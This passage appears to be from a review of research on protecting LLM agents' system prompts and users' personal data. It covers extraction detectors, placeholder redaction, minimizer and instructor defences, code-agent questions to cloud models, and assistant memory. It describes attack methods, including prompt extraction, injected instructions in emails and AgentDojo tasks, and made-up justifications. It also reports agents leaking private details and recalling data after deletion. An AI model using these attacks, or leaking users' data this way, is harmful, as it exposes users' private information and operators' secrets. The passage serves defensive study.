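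4. A graph neural network, a model that learns from the pattern of links, classifies the suspicious groups. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The pattern of links between queries adds information that their total similarity lacks. Suppose five queries have four links, each with a similarity of 0.7. The total is 2.8 whether the links form a chain, where each query resembles the one before it, or a star, where all four later queries resemble the first. AdvGuard distinguishes the two by turning every link into a point and connecting two points if their links share a query. The chain then has three connections and the star has six. Neither shape is suspicious by itself. The network learns from examples which patterns tend to accompany attacks.

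Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on four kinds of attack mixed with five collections of harmless queries. It caught 91.14% to 100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. When the harmless queries were ordinary conversations, it caught every attack query and flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard, a filter that judges each query separately, caught only about 35% of the queries from one attack, LeakAgent. The researchers also placed AdvGuard between two adaptive attacks and four models. The full prompt appeared in 1% to 9% of the reconstructions, compared with 74% to 98% without a defence. PromptKeeper did about as well in that test but needs more access. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average.

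The tests suited the method because attack queries made up a tenth of each mixed stream, which gave the software plenty of similar questions to link. Real attackers may need far fewer queries. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of their development prompts with five, too few for a group to reach 30. Until a group reaches that size, only the first step protects the prompt, and in the conversation tests it caught 69% of attack queries when used alone. An attacker with five tries would therefore probably get at least one query past it, though that query might still fail to extract anything.

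False alarms do more harm here than in a system that refuses a single answer, because a mistake in the last step ends the user's session. As with the other detectors, most alarms would be false if real attempts are rare. The highest false positive rate in the mixed tests came from school mathematics problems, which are naturally alike.

The threat model also leaves out attacks spread over several accounts or sessions. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading queries makes extraction more expensive, but the whole attack cost Zhang and colleagues less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4, and the service in their tests reset after every query. AdvGuard's protection therefore depends on whether the operator can recognise the same person across conversations. AdvGuard also reads only the user's messages, so it doesn't cover instructions planted in documents or tool results. If an agent opens mail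 from strangers, an attacker could use an email to try to extract its system prompt without AdvGuard checking the message.

### What belongs in a system prompt

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that "prompts are not secrets". They tested 11 models and recovered 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model, counting a prompt as recovered if they extracted at least 90% of its text. They also extracted a prompt from Microsoft's Bing Chat that told the model not to discuss its instructions, and one from Claude 3 that closely matched a version already made public. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reported a similarly high share of leaking models.

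The newer defences weaken that conclusion but don't overturn it. AREA and AdvGuard make extraction harder, which is worthwhile when the prompt contains only task logic and a rival could write something similar. Neither guarantees that extraction will fail, and one success is enough to compromise a password. Jiang and colleagues note that only withholding the prompt from the model would give perfect privacy. Developers can't withhold all of it, but they can leave out the parts that must stay secret.

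Learned vectors can't replace this. If the model has to write an API key into a tool call, the call only works if the vectors let the model reproduce the key exactly. A user may then get the model to include the key in an answer.

| Content | Where it belongs | What a leaked prompt then reveals |
|---|---|---|
| API keys and passwords | On the server, which adds them after the model has requested a call | That the tool exists |
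| Rules on who may see or change a record | In the tool or database, which checks the signed-in user | The rule, but no way around it |
| Private documents | In a store that releases only what this user may read | That the store exists |
| A valuable formula, for example for prices | In a program that returns only the result | Which inputs the program needs |
| Role, tone and ordinary task instructions | In the prompt | Those instructions |

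In the travel planner, the server would do what a credential proxy does for a coding agent. The model would name two places, and the server would add the mapping key and return the route. A user could still run up costs by requesting thousands of routes through the application, so the server also needs a request limit for each user.

Access rules also need to be enforced outside the prompt, even if the prompt never leaks. Suppose a personnel assistant's prompt says that only managers may see salaries. An employee may get the salaries by claiming to be a manager, without knowing the rule's wording. If the salary tool checks the employee's login instead, the claim has no effect. The server must supply the login, because a user can influence any name or role that the model fills in.

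Yang and colleagues cite two earlier incidents that show what happens when tools lack their own checks. In the programming tool Windsurf, attackers could use what they learned from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain files containing secrets. In an email assistant, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2024-5184 exposed the prompt and let attackers get past limits on the assistant's actions. Hiding the prompts better would have slowed the attackers, but a check in the tools themselves would still have worked after the leak. FireTail's *LLM07 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) also recommends enforcing security controls separately from the model. FireTail sells security products, but a developer can follow this advice without buying one.

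Task logic is harder to move out of the prompt because the model needs it for its task. It also shows in the application's normal behaviour. Jiang and colleagues tested an attack that reconstructs a prompt from answers to ordinary questions, and the secrecy instruction did not stop it in any of their cases. A defence such as AREA can slow down copying, but a determined competitor will probably still work out roughly what the prompt's instructions are.

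## Removing personal data from prompts

A developer can keep passwords out of a system prompt, but users put personal data into their messages, and the agent copies it. An agent that books a clinic appointment may put the patient's name into a search query, save it in memory, pass it to a booking tool and leave it in several logs. Redacting the logs afterwards leaves the other copies in place. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) proposes replacing personal data before the agent reads the message and restoring it only where a tool needs the real value.

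### One appointment, from message to booking

Suppose Maria Keller gives an agent her name, date of birth and phone number, and asks for an appointment at the Riverside skin clinic next week because of a spreading rash.

1. Fixed patterns find the phone number and the date of birth, and a model trained to recognise names finds "Maria Keller". Each result gets a category and a confidence score, and the software selects those above a threshold.
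2. The software replaces the three details with the placeholders PERSON_1, DATE_1 and PHONE_1. It keeps the real values in a table outside the agent's context.
3. The agent searches for free appointments, saves a note and prepares a call to the clinic's booking tool. All of these contain only the placeholders.
4. Just before the call goes out, the software checks that the booking tool may receive the real values and inserts them. The clinic gets Maria's name, while the agent's memory still contains PERSON_1.

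This works because the agent only has to pass the name on. If the clinic treated only adults, the agent could not tell from DATE_1 whether Maria was old enough. A general description such as "born in the 1980s" would let it check, but in Ma and colleagues' tests, exact identifiers appeared in the agent's final actions almost as often with such descriptions (12.9%) as with no protection (13.7%).

The table of real values also needs protection. In an analysis of the design, an intruder who read one session's table recovered every value from that session, and one who obtained the master key recovered the values from all sessions.

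Restoring personal data late keeps more of it hidden. When the software restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of them were readable in the text it released, compared with 1.6% when it waited. That difference follows directly from the design, so the agent's drafts before the final step are better evidence. They contained 4.8% of the identifiers with early restoration and 2.7% with late restoration, a difference of 2.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.6). The paper reports that waiting lowers helpfulness by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but its table gives late restoration the higher score, 2.26 against 2.15. The intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that waiting reduces helpfulness.

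### How much the detectors miss

The protection depends on step 1, because the agent can copy any identifier the detector misses. Ma and colleagues compared detectors on 300 documents from AI4Privacy, a collection of texts with labelled personal data, and on 493 recorded agent tasks from the benchmark PrivacyLens. They measured helpfulness in a separate run on 200 PrivacyLens tasks. Presidio is Microsoft's free toolkit for masking personal data. The Casper-style method imitates a browser extension that replaces real details with invented ones. The LLM sanitizer is a small language model told to rewrite the text without sensitive content.

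| Method | Identifiers left, AI4Privacy (95% interval) | Identifiers left, PrivacyLens (95% interval) | Harmless text kept | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.42 |
| Presidio | 52.2% (48.7–55.4) | 8.9% (7.7–10.2) | 97% / 93% | 2.25 |
| Casper-style | 46.7% (43.4–49.7) | 1.4% (1.0–1.7) | 95% / 91% | 1.69 |
| LLM sanitizer | 22.1% (19.0–25.2) | 60.3% (56.5–64.5) | 94% / 93% | 2.33 |
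| BodhiPromptShield, learned detector | 7.4% (6.3–8.7) | 1.8% (1.4–2.2) | 80% / 75% | 2.21 |
| BodhiPromptShield, default detector | 56.3% (53.1–59.5) | 11.2% (9.6–12.9) | 70% / 60% | – |

On AI4Privacy, the learned detector leaves about a seventh as many identifiers in the text as Presidio does. On PrivacyLens, where most identifiers are email addresses and names in regular formats, it does about as well as the Casper-style method. The LLM sanitizer's results vary so much between the two collections that operators could not rely on it without testing it on their own text.

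The differences must come mainly from detection, because every method in the table cleaned the text at the same point, before the agent makes copies. The paper attributes the differences to the choice of that point. The 300 documents were "held-out", which suggests that the learned detector had trained on others from the same collection, an advantage Presidio did not have. The software comes with the default detector switched on, so a company that installed it unchanged would get roughly Presidio's level of protection on text like AI4Privacy's, and lose far more harmless text.

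Removing personal data early limits how far it spreads. Without protection, 48.7% of the identifiers in AI4Privacy reached the search query, 74.8% reached the tool call and 100% reached the memory. With the learned detector, 3.4% reached the memory.

The learned detector also removes a fifth to a quarter of the harmless text. If it mistook "next week" for a personal date, the agent could not choose a slot for Maria. Invented replacements disrupt the agent's work more than removal does, because the agent treats them as true.

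### What the remaining text reveals

With every identifier removed, Maria's message still reveals that someone with a spreading rash wants to visit the Riverside skin clinic next week. A colleague who knows that Maria has taken a morning off could probably guess that she wrote it.

A person read 102 texts and judged whether a particular sensitive fact was still apparent. It was apparent in 100% of the unprotected texts, 52.9% of those cleaned with Presidio and 35.3% of those cleaned with the learned detector. Because there were only 17 texts per method, the learned detector's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11.8% to 58.8%, but it is clearly an improvement over no protection. A language model that judged the same texts agreed with the person hardly more often than chance, so a developer who used one to check the cleaning could be badly misled.

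In another test, a model had to pick the removed value from four candidates of the same kind. It was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Agents also pass on facts that have no names attached. With the learned detector, the agent's final action revealed a secret in 29.0% of the 200 PrivacyLens tasks, down from 38.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a larger model as the agent, the drop was 18.5 percentage points.

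Removing more text would not solve this. No detector can decide from the word "rash" alone whether to remove it, because the clinic needs to know about the rash, but a shop where Maria buys shoes should not be told.

### Choosing data by its recipient

Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, whether information should be shared depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality. For example, the clinic can receive details of Maria's rash in confidence. The shop can have her delivery address, which the clinic may not need for a booking.

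*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design based on the theory. Before the agent contacts anybody, a "minimizer" model reads the user's task and stored data and selects the details the task requires. A second model talks to the outside party and can access only those details. If a restaurant invents an emergency to obtain Maria's medical history, the second model may accept the story, but it can't disclose the history because it doesn't have it. If a clinic has a good reason to request more, the agent can ask Maria.

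The tests of AirGapAgent used 20 invented people with 26 personal details each, and eight tasks such as booking a table or answering a doctor's questions. On an easier subset, an ordinary agent running Gemini Ultra protected 94.4% of private details from plain questions, but only 45.2% when the question contained a made-up justification. AirGapAgent protected 97.2% from plain questions and 96.7% from those with a made-up justification. With plain questions, however, it shared only 88.7% of the details the task required, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent.

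These results somewhat overstate how well the design works, because Gemini Ultra had also drafted the labels for what was appropriate to share. One label allowed a recruiter to learn a candidate's holiday preferences. The minimizer also needs a precise task description. When it received only a broad one, such as "health", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

The figures are now historical. Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, which the researchers also tested, are long out of date, and each test conversation was one question and one answer. In later tests, agents exchange many messages with attackers who change tactics.

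*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three defences with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The first is a fixed privacy instruction, and the second is a guard model that blocks improper messages. The third, which the paper proposes, is an "instructor" model that reads what has just come in and writes advice before the agent acts. In one example, an assistant may tell a colleague when a meeting takes place but must not reveal the organiser's ID number. The instructor might then advise the agent to give the time and decline to give the number.

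The researchers then trained the instructor on its failures. Software cut each failed conversation just before the leak, the instructor wrote new advice, and its reward depended on what the agent shared next. The researchers also used failed conversations to improve the other two defences. The results from before training and those under new attacks come from 15 scenarios, and the other results come from 100 new ones.

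| Defence | Private items protected, before training | Private items protected, after training | Permitted items shared, after training | Private items protected, after training, under new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – | – | – |
| Privacy instruction | 48.1% | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Guard model | 47.0% | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Instructor | 75.9% | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

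The agent shares less with the guard because the guard blocks a message without indicating what to change. The agent may send similar messages until it gives up, even though it was permitted to share part of the answer. Rewarding the instructor for privacy alone also reduced sharing. The instructor then protected 97.4% of private items, but the agent shared only 48.0% of the permitted ones.

The paper's main score combines both aims:

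AD = 2nₛ / (nₛ + nᵤ + Nₛ)

Here nₛ is the number of permitted items the agent shared, nᵤ the number of private items it leaked, and Nₛ the number of permitted items it should have shared. With two permitted items and one private one, an agent that reveals all three scores 4/5, or 80%, while an agent that shares one permitted item and leaks nothing scores 2/3, or 67%. The score therefore ranks an agent that leaks private data above one that gives an incomplete answer, which few people would want from an assistant with access to their medical records. The unprotected agent's score also stayed at about 66% when stronger attacks cut protection from 35.5% to 8.8%, so the separate privacy figures are more useful.

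Even after training, new attacks obtained about a fifth of the private items. The instructor reads the attacker's messages, so a convincing lie can mislead both it and the agent. Any defence has this weakness if a model makes the privacy decision from a conversation that the attacker helps to write. Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal to avoid it. AirGapAgent avoids it in another way, by having its minimizer choose the data before the first outside message arrives, so its basic design has held up better than its reported results.

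### How little a model needs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the processing of personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal data a prompt must include for the model to answer it well. Their software can keep each detail, replace it with something more general, or delete it. It starts with the most heavily cleaned prompt that seems workable and restores details step by step until the answer is good enough. For everyday requests, an answer is good enough if a judge model finds it no worse than the answer to the full prompt.

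When GPT-5 answered everyday requests, the software could delete 85.7% of the personal details and generalise 8.6%, but had to keep 5.7% unchanged. With a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, it had to keep 69.7% unchanged. This helps privacy because small models can run on the user's own device, while the most capable ones usually run on a company's servers.

However, the search can't serve as a privacy filter, because the answering model has to see the full prompt to produce the answer used for comparison. A practical filter would have to predict what to remove. The models Zhou and colleagues tested did this poorly. They mostly shared more than necessary, often by generalising a detail they could have deleted.

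Generalised details are also easier to reconstruct than deleted ones. Other models recovered the exact original text for 5.6% to 14.9% of generalised details, depending on the collection, and for 2.7% to 7.7% of deleted ones. These rates are far below the 64.0% in Ma and colleagues' test because the models here had no list of candidates. An employer trying to work out which of four employees wrote a complaint has such a list, so that case is closer to Ma and colleagues' test.

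### When the secret is the text itself

Source code may be confidential even if it contains no personal data. A company can run a small coding model on its own machines and let it send questions to a stronger model in the cloud when it can't solve a problem, but each question may quote private code. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe private parts of a program by their role and type. Instead of quoting a function's name, the model might write that data from different customers is getting mixed up and request advice on whether the key for a user's stored data should also identify the customer.

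The training examples came from questions the model had asked during successful repairs. Another model rewrote each question. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it contained fewer private names and the repair still passed its tests. To check the repair, software replayed it from that question onward, with the cloud model answering the rewritten version.

The table shows results on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cloud model. A copied fragment is a sequence of five tokens taken directly from the code.

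| Local model | Problems solved | Runs with a question | Private names per question | Copied fragments per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no cloud model | 25.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Untrained, free to ask | 24.6% | 4.8% | 4.42 | 8.4 |
| Untrained, with a privacy instruction | 23.8% | 1.4% | 4.64 | 9.5 |
| Untrained, with placeholders | 25.0% | 4.6% | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Trained | 37.6% | 7.4% | 1.20 | 5.9 |

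The privacy instruction made the model ask less often but did not make its questions safer, an effect the paper calls "privacy by silence". A test that counted only the total number of leaked names would have shown an improvement.

In a comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 as the cloud model, training on rewrites without checking the repair reduced private names per question from 2.31 to 1.60, but problems solved fell from 40.6% to 22.4%. The trained model probably learned to leave out details the cloud model needed.

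Most of the gain in problems solved comes from the training rather than from better questions, since the trained model solved 36.2% without a cloud model. DeepSeek's advice added only 1.4 points, so a company could disconnect it, lose little and disclose nothing. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8 added 4.4 points, which is a better reason to accept some disclosure.

The counts cover only literal copying. A cloud provider that receives a question about mixed-up customer data learns of a serious fault in the company's product, even if the question contains no private names. Placeholders don't prevent this, and they also leave the surrounding code in the prompt.

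### What an agent should remember

Many assistants save information from one conversation for use in later ones. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) examined this in *FORGETMENOT*, using free accounts of five products in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each and mentioned the details during ordinary tasks, without asking the assistant to remember anything. They deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory, and checked which details the assistant still had. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and checked again.

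In a second version of the test, the details came in pasted text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this". The first two columns of figures are for ordinary conversations. Replika's first figure is calculated from the reported average.

| Assistant | Details stored | Details shown in the memory list | Direct questions that revealed a detail after deletion: ordinary conversation | The same: pasted text |
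|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

ChatGPT stored about twice as many details as it showed, so a user who reviewed the list would see only about half of them. Most products stored more when the user pasted text, and the share that Copilot stored rose to 65.1%, although the user had only wanted help with the text.

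The deletion figures are less stable. Copilot revealed far less after deletion in the pasted-text version, even though it had stored more. The test used only two invented people, so such differences are hard to interpret and the figures should not be used to rank the products. But every assistant revealed some information after deletion in at least one version, in some cases including health problems and sexual orientation.

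Stored details can also reach other people. Of the five, only Gemini sent emails by itself in the tests. In a trial with prompts designed to draw out stored details, 31.9% of its responses disclosed the targeted detail to the recipient, although the detail had not come up in that conversation.

This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that office assistants and tool-using agents broke privacy and safety norms more often with memory than without it, and that the rate rose as memory accumulated. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the benchmark CIMemories gives a model a user's stored details and a task, and labels which details are improper to share, such as medical history in a loan application. Frontier models in 2025 shared details labeled improper at rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via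 Structured Memory* (2026).

Memory therefore needs rules of its own. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on what an agent writes to memory, how long it keeps it, when it may retrieve it and how it deletes it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds the test from contextual integrity, that later uses must suit the setting in which the agent stored the information. Jarin and colleagues want assistants to tell users what they are storing, why and for how long, and to ask for consent before keeping sensitive details. For Maria, such rules might look like this:

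| Information | Should the agent keep it? | Who may receive it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers morning appointments | Yes | Anyone she books with | Until she changes it |
| Phone number | Yes, outside the context and behind a placeholder | Services that must call her | Until she deletes it |
| Date of birth | Only if she agrees | Clinics and others that must check it | Until she deletes it |
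| Rash | Only if she agrees | The clinic | Until the treatment ends |

Deletion has to cover summaries and other copies as well as the visible entry. Jarin and colleagues propose counting information as deleted only when it can no longer be retrieved or affect later answers and tool calls. Rules for single entries still miss facts that only a combination of entries reveals, such as a pregnancy that nobody mentioned but that several appointments and purchases suggest. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such hidden risks across sessions.

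### What stays exposed

Some personal data can't be removed because the recipient needs it. The clinic can't treat Maria without her name and a description of the rash, and once it has this data, keeping it safe depends on the clinic's own security.

The company that runs the model receives everything the model reads. If the replacement software runs on Maria's device, it can keep her name out of the prompts the company stores. But the company may already know her name from her account or payment details, and the prompts still have to mention her rash so that the agent can choose the right clinic. Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude a provider's retention of data for training from their threat model. Maria's remaining protections are the company's terms, the law and, if her device is powerful enough, a model that runs locally.

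Placeholders also do not stop prompt injection. In 74 AgentDojo cases where planted instructions told the agent to send user data to an attacker, the attack succeeded 74.3% of the time without protection and 63.5% of the time when BodhiPromptShield restored the real values only for recipients the user had named. The difference could be due to chance. With this protection, however, the stolen data is less useful because the attacker usually receives a placeholder instead of the real detail.
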